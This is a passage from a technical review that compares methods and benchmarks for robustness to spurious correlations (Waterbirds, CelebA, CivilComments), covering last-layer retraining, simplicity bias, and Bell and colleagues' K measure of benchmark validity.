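| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
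| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Plain ERM scored 21.8 points higher on Waterbirds and 31.9 points higher on CelebA than in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Before any balancing, Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. The wider search probably explains much of this. On Waterbirds, for example, the best ERM setting used batches of 4 images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues always used 128. The fifth-best setting still reached 79.4%, so the improvement was not due to a single lucky setting.

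This strong baseline depends on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across these three datasets and MultiNLI. The lower published scores for ERM may therefore be more realistic for someone who has not noticed the spurious correlation.

Class reweighting, which balances the classes, closes part of the gap between standard training and the best method that uses group labels in training. It closes 0.6 of 3.6 points (17%) on Waterbirds and 3.2 of 7.2 points (44%) on CelebA, though the CelebA gain is no larger than the spread between runs. Group subsampling, which has no adaptive weights, is the best method on Waterbirds, and on CelebA it closes about two-thirds of the gap that class reweighting leaves.

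Group subsampling works with very little data. On Waterbirds it keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, for a total of 224, less than 5% of the original training set, yet networks trained on them had the highest score in the table. On CelebA it keeps 5,548 images, or 3.4%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods waste most of the data. ImageNet pretraining presumably helps a great deal, since 112 pictures of waterbirds would hardly be enough to train a network from scratch to recognize them.

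Discarding data also makes a method less dependent on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. This agrees with the earlier finding that giving some examples extra weight stops mattering once a network fits every example. Removing examples still has an effect because it changes the data the network fits.

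How the classes are balanced can matter as much as whether they are balanced. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to convergence with standard settings. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy first improved with class reweighting, then collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting, because each image of a blond man, for example, appears in training far more often than it otherwise would. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from the same technique.

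Class subsampling, by contrast, helped on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man and raises that group's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It hurt on Waterbirds because reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the techniques by discarding some of the larger class and reweighting the rest. Their best class-balanced scores were 81.1% on Waterbirds, 74.1% on CelebA and 77.6% on the four-group version of CivilComments. Choosing a technique by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice on all three datasets as using group labels.

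### CivilComments

Class imbalance explains more of the gap between ERM and group-balanced methods on CivilComments than on the image datasets. In Idrissi and colleagues' results, class reweighting closes 6.2 of the 10.7 points (58%) between ERM and the best group-balanced method, a gain well outside the spread between runs. Koh and colleagues' class-balanced network scored 69.2% on the sixteen groups, close to JTT's 69.3% and group DRO's 69.9%. *Just Train Twice* acknowledges that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

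The four-group version of CivilComments gives a similar result. In LaBonte and colleagues' 2023 comparison, class reweighting with early stopping scored 78.9% and group DRO 80.4%. Their experiments with last-layer retraining separate the effects of class balance and group balance more clearly. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 57.6% with unbalanced data, 80.4% with balanced classes and 81.8% with balanced groups, so class balance accounted for 94% of the gain. On CelebA, the scores were 41.9%, 73.7% and 87.0%, and class balance accounted for 71% of the gain.

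The same calculation means little for Waterbirds, because each class in the validation images used for retraining is already split evenly between the backgrounds. On CivilComments, the held-out comments have nearly the same proportions as the training set, so balancing the classes leaves the link between identity and toxicity in place. Balancing them still produces almost the whole gain, which suggests that the link was not the main cause of the low scores.

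Identity mentions may still have some effect, since balancing groups instead of classes added 4.5 points (from 67.5% to 72.0%) in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. But the roughly 12 points that JTT and group DRO gain on this dataset are hard to treat as evidence that they remove a spurious correlation, because a method that never uses the identity labels in training gains about as much.

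### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports the best recent results without any group labels, even for choosing settings. The researchers sort the images in each class into clusters by similarity, and these clusters often match the background or the person's gender. They fine-tune an image generator on the clusters and use it to produce extra images for the rare ones. They then train a network on the real and generated images, and refit its last layer on a balanced set of generated images. The table compares their scores with recent results for methods that use group information.

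| Method | Group information | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, 2026 | None | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| DDB, 2025 | To guide generation or choose a model | 93.0 | 85.8 |
| Jo and colleagues' extension of group DRO, 2025 | Training and validation | 90.8 | 90.4 |

DDB also generates images, using a segmentation model to find the objects in a picture. PDE, a somewhat older method, reached 91.0% on CelebA in the comparison by Jo and colleagues. None of these scores is clearly above those group DRO achieved in 2019, which were 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. DDB's lead of 1.6 points on Waterbirds is about one standard error, and PDE's lead on CelebA amounts to about four more correctly classified photographs.

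These papers test only on images, so there is no comparable recent result for CivilComments. Older results are 72.0% from Idrissi and colleagues, using sixteen groups, and 81.8% from last-layer retraining, using four. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from 2026, still includes the dataset.

The standard image benchmarks no longer separate the leading methods that use group labels. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, the four group-label methods other than last-layer retraining score between 89.2% and 90.8% on Waterbirds, a range of about ten birds. The leading methods without group labels still differ somewhat. On CelebA, SAGE scores 7.7 points above MaskTune, the best earlier method without group labels in the SAGE paper's comparison, a gap of about 14 blond men. On Waterbirds, SAGE leads the best earlier method by only 0.8 points.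 SAGE also uses CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two models trained on very large collections of images with text, so its lead does not come only from making better use of the benchmark's own training images.

How well the benchmarks separate robust training from ordinary training (ERM) depends on the ERM baseline. Luo and colleagues report ERM worst-group accuracies of 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA, and Jo and colleagues report 62.6% and 47.7%. Idrissi and colleagues had reached 85.5% and 79.7% with ERM five years earlier. Against that older baseline, the gains from SAGE, Luo and colleagues' method, shrink from 16.3 and 41.1 points to 4.0 and 6.0, and Jo and colleagues' gains shrink from 28.2 and 42.7 points to 5.3 and 10.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAGE, because the older baseline was tuned on group labels and SAGE was not, but it is fair to Jo and colleagues, who also tuned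 on them.

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the ERM baseline's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, while the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. These ranges overlap, so a robust method in one setting can do worse than ERM in another. The study refits only the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training setup, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others here.

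Removing the minority groups from training makes Waterbirds much harder. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 82% with the full training set and about 28% without the minority groups. The remaining images show only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the groups are identical to the classes and give group DRO no information about whether to rely on the bird or the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% with the same 100% correlation, using pretrained vision-language models and no minority-group annotations. The two results come from different experiments, and the pretrained models may account for much of the difference.

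## Which features networks learn and which they use

A network that classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird may never have learned what gulls look like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the trees. Worst-group accuracy can be equally low in both cases. Under the extreme form of simplicity bias, which Shah and colleagues found with digits and vehicles, the network would never have learned what gulls look like.

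We can separate the two cases because an image network such as ResNet-50 has two parts. Most of its layers turn an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, the features $z$, and the final layer computes a score $w\cdot z+b$ from them. If $z$ contains information that distinguishes gulls from woodpeckers, changing $w$ is enough to make the network use it, but otherwise no choice of $w$ will help.

### Retraining only the last layer

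The last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues tests this directly:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the final layer and keep all the others fixed.
3. Take every validation example from the smallest group, and equally many random ones from each other group.
4. Fit a new final layer to these examples by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty (a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights) that sets many weights to exactly zero.
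5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

The weights need the penalty because Waterbirds has only 532 balanced validation images for fitting 2,048 of them. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it using half of the validation set, then refit the weights on the whole set. The table gives their results as percentages, using sixteen groups for CivilComments.

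| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The retrained networks' worst-group scores are within 1.5 points of group DRO's on all three datasets. Since retraining did not change the features, the ERM networks' features must already have contained most of the necessary information about birds and hair.

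The inference is weaker for CivilComments. Raising $b$ alone would make a network flag more comments, which improves accuracy on toxic comments without changing how the network weighs an insult against an identity mention. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, balancing the classes produced almost all of the gain from retraining on this dataset.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested their Waterbirds networks on birds pasted onto plain grey. A network trained on the standard data scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained without minority images scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary test. A network trained only on grey images scored just slightly higher, at 95.5%, so training on images with scenery had barely reduced the other networks' ability to recognize birds.

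The network trained on grey images scored only 75.2% on the ordinary test images, although its Waterbirds training contained no scenery to associate with either label. Busy backgrounds might themselves cause some of the errors that people attribute to the spurious correlation, though a network fine-tuned without any backgrounds is an unusual case.

Networks trained on the digit-and-vehicle images without pretraining gave a similar result. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear layer using the network's features could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without digits. This failed only when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the other half of the image was as hard to recognize as a vehicle. None of the three benchmarks, in its standard form, has a perfect correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

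### How much weight the scenery deserves

An ERM network gives the bird too little weight for a test set with equal groups, but perhaps not for images with the training proportions. Consider a classifier that always recognizes the background and can name the type of bird correctly 94% of the time from the bird alone, about as often as the networks did on grey. Assume that its evidence from the bird, expressed as log odds, is normally distributed with mean $\pm d^2/2$ and standard deviation $d$. An accuracy of 94% then means $d=3.11$. If the classifier combines bird and background so as to make the fewest errors on images with the training proportions, its accuracy on waterbirds on land is

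$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2/2-\ln(3498/56)}{d}\right)\approx 59\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this ideal classifier with ERM networks from Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*.

| Group | Ideal for training proportions | ERM, Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.8 | 99.6 |
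| Landbird on water | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 98.3 | 96.5 |

The match is rough, and the third row depends strongly on the assumptions. If the bird alone were enough 97% of the time, the ideal classifier would score 78% on waterbirds on land. Still, a learner with no special tendency towards simple cues would make errors of about this size if it were fitted to data in which a forest is such strong evidence for a landbird.

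Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the last layer's behaviour follows the group proportions. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for ERM training and for retraining. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the data held out for retraining. Retraining significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was better balanced than the original training data, and reduced it when the held-out data was less balanced. On CivilComments, a retrained network scored almost the same as an ERM network trained entirely on data with the held-out set's group proportions.

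Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on class-balanced data can repair the collapse that class reweighting causes on CelebA. The retrained network performed as well as the best class-balanced ERM network, so the overfitting had apparently left the features usable.

### Measuring the features separately

Izmailov and colleagues measured the quality of a network's core features by retraining its last layer and recording worst-group accuracy. They also fitted a second linear layer to predict the spurious attribute from the same features. This method measures only what a linear layer can extract, so it would miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. The table shows their scores before and after retraining. The CivilComments scores use four groups, and the group DRO scores use early stopping.

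| Dataset | ERM, before | ERM, after | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| CelebA | 44 | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| CivilComments | 61 | 79 | 80 | 77 |

Retraining the last layer almost eliminates group DRO's large lead, so its advantage must lie mainly in that layer's weights. The benefit of regularization also disappeared in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, where ERM models trained without weight decay (the L2 penalty) had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining but the highest afterward.

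The choice of network mattered more than the training method. Across 78 networks on each image dataset, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy. Each additional point of average accuracy came with about four points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and nearly five on CelebA. The best results, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, came from ConvNext, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Before retraining, a ConvNext network already reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, but no network exceeded 51% on CelebA, so better features alone did not lead to better weights there.

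The 97.2% is higher than the 93% that someone who identified every bird correctly would score on the original Waterbirds labels. To reach it, the network must have classified roughly three in five of the mislabelled songbirds as waterbirds. The retraining set contains about 18 of these songbirds, apparently enough for a linear layer on such detailed features to learn part of the labelling error.

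### Features that mix the two cues

Retraining the last layer cannot separate two cues if the same feature responds to both. Le and colleagues looked for such features using photographs of skin lesions, where the task is to tell malignant from benign. Nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones do. They therefore pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets, so that all four combinations of diagnosis and patch were present.

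| Group | ERM | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one that ERM classified least well, so they report a worst-group improvement from 64.4% to 85.8%. After retraining, however, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest score, at 77.7%.

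It is also unclear how much the patch misled the ERM network. The network was about as accurate on malignant lesions with a patch as on those without one. Its low accuracy on both could be due to class imbalance, since the training set has 7.5 benign images for every malignant one. After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with a patch, possibly because the new layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

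Retraining the last layer set 96% of its weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Among the features that remained, Le and colleagues found some that respond to the lesion when there is no patch but to the patch when there is one. A network that uses these features can still rely on the patch despite a good worst-group score. Le and colleagues identified the features from activation maps, which show the image regions a feature responds to. They caution that these maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

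In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found less mixing in the benchmarks. They retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, and counted the features with substantial weights. Predicting the bird used 135 features and predicting the background used 72, with only 6 in common. They interpret this as two nearly separate subnetworks. However, random draws of 135 and 72 features from the 1,622 that had substantial weights before retraining would also share about 6 on average. In CelebA the overlap was 12, against about 14 expected by chance. The two cues are therefore not especially entangled, but these counts don't show that training separated them.

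Removing the shared features reduced accuracy on the bird only slightly, from about 92% to 89%. Mixed features therefore do not seem to be a serious obstacle to retraining for Waterbirds and CelebA, though they may be for the skin images.

### Whether the spurious cue is the simpler one

Simplicity bias can explain why a network relies on a spurious cue only if the cue is simpler than the core feature. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where the forests and lakes are easy to recognize. Qiu and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how long gradient training takes to learn it. They argue that popular benchmarks such as Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are biased towards cues that are much easier to learn than the core feature.

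In CelebA, the label may well be easier to learn than the spurious cue. Blond hair is largely a matter of colour, whereas gender depends on many details of a face. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, a 2026 paper on when networks abandon shortcuts, uses blond hair as the spurious cue in a CelebA task where the label is smiling. When Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a CelebA network, it predicted hair colour with about 91% accuracy and gender with about 79%, though the comparison favours hair colour because the network had been trained on it. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to predict from the features of many networks as training on hair colour went on, which would be unexpected if gender were the easy cue on which the networks mainly relied.

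In CivilComments, neither cue is clearly simpler, because a single word can reveal an identity or be an insult. Qiu and colleagues point out that the two cues are intertwined in a comment's wording, and they describe training on such datasets as varied and not fully understood.

### The order in which networks learn the cues

Two theoretical results show how much the strength of a correlation should affect the order of learning. Qiu and colleagues consider a network in which one part has learned the spurious cue as well as possible and the rest has learned nothing yet. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, the gradient that teaches the core feature shrinks to

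$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

of its size without the correlation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the cue to be learned faster at the start: $\beta^s(2\lambda-1)>\beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the data. The table applies both formulas to the benchmarks, with the two classes weighted equally.

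| Dataset | Cue agrees with label | Core-feature gradient that remains | Strength the cue needs, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% | 19% | 1.1 times |
| CelebA | 71% | 82% | 2.3 times |
| CivilComments | 60% | 96% | 4.9 times |

Both results come from highly simplified models, so the figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that scenery could make a network learn bird features about five times more slowly, while identity mentions should hardly slow its learning of toxicity.

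Experiments on Waterbirds agree with the predicted order. In the 2026 paper's ResNet-50, the part of the output due to the scenery settled much sooner than the part due to the bird. After one epoch, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network scored 6.7% on the worst group, waterbirds on land, and 93.8% on average. Class imbalance alone can't explain the gap between the two waterbird groups. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so a network that had barely begun to recognize them would do badly on both groups, but to average 93.8%, this network must have been right on at least 77% of waterbirds on water.

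The network that scored 6.7% may still have learned something about birds. If it could identify a bird's type 80% of the time from the bird alone, the ideal weighting described above would give about 5% on waterbirds on land, because the evidence from the bird would be too weak to overcome odds of 62 to 1.

Some methods rely on this early phase to find the minority groups. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) presents SPARE, which sorts the images of each class into clusters by the network's output after an epoch or two, then samples the small clusters more often during training. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds with clusters from epoch 2, and 90.3% on CelebA with clusters from epoch 1. The researchers used validation group labels to choose the epoch, but considered only the first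 two.

SPARE's success on CelebA is harder to explain by its theory. Early in training, a cue's effect on the output should be proportional to the number of positive examples that contain it minus the number of negative examples that do. With waterbirds as the positive class, this difference, as a share of the training set, is +0.18 for water and −0.72 for land. In CelebA, with blond people as the positive class, it is −0.30 for women and −0.40 for men. If the features are equally strong, background should therefore separate the groups about nine times as strongly as gender does. The CelebA clusters may partly reflect something other than gender, such as how much hair is visible.

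Qiu and colleagues tested several methods, including JTT and SPARE, that infer groups from a network early in training. The methods identified minority examples well when the cue was much easier to learn than the core feature, as in Waterbirds, but did poorly on the real datasets tested. They also failed on a harder artificial task, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the cue, where the network learned both at the same time.

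The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also affect which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on artificial data with a complex core feature and a simple cue. Networks trained with Adam learned the core feature better and retained less of the cue. Researchers commonly use SGD for Waterbirds and CelebA but a variant of Adam for CivilComments, so differences in results between the datasets may come partly from the optimizer.

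### What pretraining does to the test

Nearly all of these image experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the network already has features for birds and scenes. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 pretrained this way, without training the other layers on Waterbirds, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. With a ConvNext pretrained on ImageNet-22k, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, the score was 94% before the other layers were trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning.

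When a network starts from pretrained weights, a high score after last-layer retraining shows that its features contain information about the bird, but ERM on Waterbirds may have done little more than preserve those features. The benchmark then mainly measures which existing features training uses. For these networks, "early in training" also means early in fine-tuning. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues trained from random weights on a subset of ImageNet, where they used clusters from epoch 8 and expected such clusters to form later than in pretrained networks.

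Training from random weights is a fairer test of what networks learn. After last-layer retraining, Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 94% on Waterbirds when it had been pretrained and 56% when it had started from random weights. On CelebA, the scores were 88% and 86%. Qiu and colleagues also report that a randomly initialized network fails to learn the bird. The claim that the network never learns the core feature is therefore close to true for Waterbirds without pretraining.

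Simplicity bias is one possible reason, but 4,795 images may also be too few for a network to learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds, whatever the background. Training from random weights on a version with no correlation between bird and scenery would help separate these explanations. If that network also stayed near 56%, the correlation with scenery would not be the cause. Neither paper reports this control. The CelebA result suggests that the amount of data matters, since CelebA's training set is 34 times as large, although hair colour is probably also easier to learn than bird type.

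The evidence for simplicity bias is strongest on Waterbirds, where the background is easy to recognize and affects the network's output before the bird does. Even there, the usual pretrained networks show a milder bias than Shah and colleagues described, because they retain information about the bird and give it a weight that roughly suits the training proportions. On CelebA, low accuracy on blond men is poor evidence of a preference for simple cues, since hair colour may be a simpler cue than gender. On CivilComments, nobody has shown that networks learn to detect identity mentions before they learn to detect toxicity.

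## Whether the benchmarks rank methods alike

If Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments measure the same weakness, a training method that does well on one should also do well on the others. Bell and colleagues examined this for a larger set of benchmarks and found that the ranking of methods often differs from one benchmark to another. They used the published scores from *Change is Hard*, for which Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks on twelve datasets. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. Bell and colleagues count 22 methods in that work, but the table they use, in which every method had group labels, lists 19.

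The most striking disagreement is between Waterbirds and NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of objects, plants and animals in six settings such as grass, water or dim light. Last-layer retraining has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.0%) and the second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%). The table below, calculated from Yang and colleagues' scores, shows how closely the 19 methods' worst-group accuracies agree between pairs of benchmarks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Bell and colleagues use the correlation of scores (Pearson's r), while the correlation of ranks depends only on the order of the methods.

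| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | 0.16 |

The correlation of scores between Waterbirds and CelebA is low mainly because of one method, MMD, which is designed to make a network's features similar across groups. MMD scored 83.9% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. Without it, the correlation is 0.70. The negative correlation with NICO++, −0.15, also depends on one method, last-layer retraining, and becomes 0.18 when that method is removed. With only 19 methods, the sign of this correlation is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.33.

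NICO++ is also an odd benchmark to compare with Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues do not list it among the datasets with a spurious correlation, and its 60 classes and six settings make 360 groups, at least one of which has no training images. With so many small groups, it is hard to draw the balanced sample that last-layer retraining needs. The method's average accuracy on NICO++ was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, probably because the new layer had learned from too little data. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, the method balanced the 60 classes instead and came first on both NICO++ and Waterbirds.

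The three main benchmarks are more consistent about which kind of method works than about which method is best. The same ten methods are the top ten on both CelebA and CivilComments, and nearly all of them work by making small groups count for more. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.72 across all the methods compared but −0.07 among these ten. The ten score between 69.6% and 73.7% on CivilComments, so small differences can easily change their order.

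### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM network's accuracy across groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
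3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task, which they call $K$. They train one network with ERM and another with a reweighted loss, in which each example's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group. $K$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reweighted network gives to the correct labels of the worst test group, divided by the probability that the ERM network gives to them:

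$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X$ stands for the inputs in the worst group, $Y$ for their labels, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ for the two networks. The published values are so small that they are probably averages per example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, a $K$ of 1.32 means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network gives it, and a $K$ of 2.39 means about 11 times.

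Bell and colleagues score a benchmark's convergent validity by pairing it with each of the other benchmarks. For each pair, they plot the correlation between methods' scores on the two benchmarks against the difference between the benchmarks' values of $K$. They then fit a straight line to these points. A validity score of 0.41 means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for every unit of difference in $K$.

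| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
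| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – |

CheXpert contains chest X-rays, MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and ImageNetBG contains ImageNet photographs for testing whether models rely on backgrounds. Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants lack convergent validity. They give no cut-off for any of the measures, but they fail ImageNetBG on discriminative power with a spread of 2.16 points and pass Animals vs. Plants with 2.96.

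Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments all do reasonably well on these measures. But Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender label reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

### Checking K by changing the data

Bell and colleagues tested $K$ on datasets where they knew how it should change. They made Citybirds by running the Waterbirds script with streets and downtowns as one background and farms and fields as the other. The group sizes stayed the same, and $K$ was 1.32 for both datasets.

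Animals vs. Plants also has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its spurious attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on pretrained features could not identify the continent better than chance. A network can hardly rely on a cue it cannot detect, and $K$ was only 0.22. Mutual information, a common measure of the association between an attribute and a label, depends only on the group sizes, so it is identical for the two datasets.

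Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA raised $K$. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered $K$, and a plain grey background had the same effect as complete noise. Adding noise to the birds raised $K$, presumably because the network then relied more on the background. These checks support the claim that $K$ depends on the strength of a correlation and on how easily a network can learn each cue. They come mostly from variants of a single dataset, so they are weaker evidence that $K$ ranks very different datasets correctly.

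### Problems with K

$K$ measures how much reweighting helps, so it can understate the harm from a spurious correlation when reweighting works poorly. In Sagawa and colleagues' MultiNLI runs, reweighting did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO did much better. The $K$ of −0.15 for MultiNLI may therefore reflect a weakness of reweighting rather than the absence of a harmful correlation. Bell and colleagues recomputed $K$ with group DRO instead, and the two versions correlated at 0.97. But that figure covers all the benchmarks and the altered datasets together, so the two values of $K$ for a single benchmark could still differ considerably.

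Reweighting by group also corrects for rare labels, and $K$ does not separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues' CivilComments test set has 71,854 entries, so it evidently contains only the overlapping identity groups. It has about 4.6 non-toxic entries for every toxic one. If an ERM network that makes no use of identities gives a toxic comment a 20% chance of being toxic, multiplying the odds by 4.6 to balance the labels raises this to 53%, which alone contributes 0.98 to $K$. The reported value for CivilComments is 1.00, so class imbalance could account for nearly all of it.

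Because $K$ uses only the worst group, it also does not measure any harm that reweighting does to the others. It uses probabilities rather than right and wrong answers, so a few confident mistakes can change it noticeably. If the reweighted network lowered its probability for the given label from 0.1 to 0.001 on ten of CelebA's 180 test images of blond men, $K$ would fall by about 0.26 without any change in accuracy. The network is likely to make such confident "mistakes" on dark-haired men wrongly labelled blond. Bell and colleagues found that randomly changing the attribute labels made $K$ less able to detect the correlation, but they report no such test for wrong class labels.

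The validity scores also have problems. Each slope comes from at most ten other benchmarks, and fewer after Bell and colleagues exclude those that fail the first two requirements. Waterbirds and Citybirds, which have the highest validity scores, show the same birds and have the same $K$. If methods perform similarly on both, comparing the two adds a point with high agreement at zero difference in $K$, which makes both slopes steeper. Recalculating the Waterbirds score without Citybirds would show how much of the 0.41 comes from this overlap.

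Bell and colleagues caution that $K$ depends on the type of network, so values from ResNet-50, which they use for images, are not comparable with values from BERT, which they use for text. The score of 0.30 for CivilComments conflicts with this caution. The only other text benchmark is MultiNLI, so the slope for CivilComments must come largely from comparing $K$ across the two networks. Bell and colleagues do leave CivilComments out when they use $K$ to choose a method.

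### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest using $K$ to choose a method for a new dataset. The user would calculate the dataset's $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this rule on eight datasets, including Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. They compared it with using the method that has the highest average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (resampling).

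| Dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best method on nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
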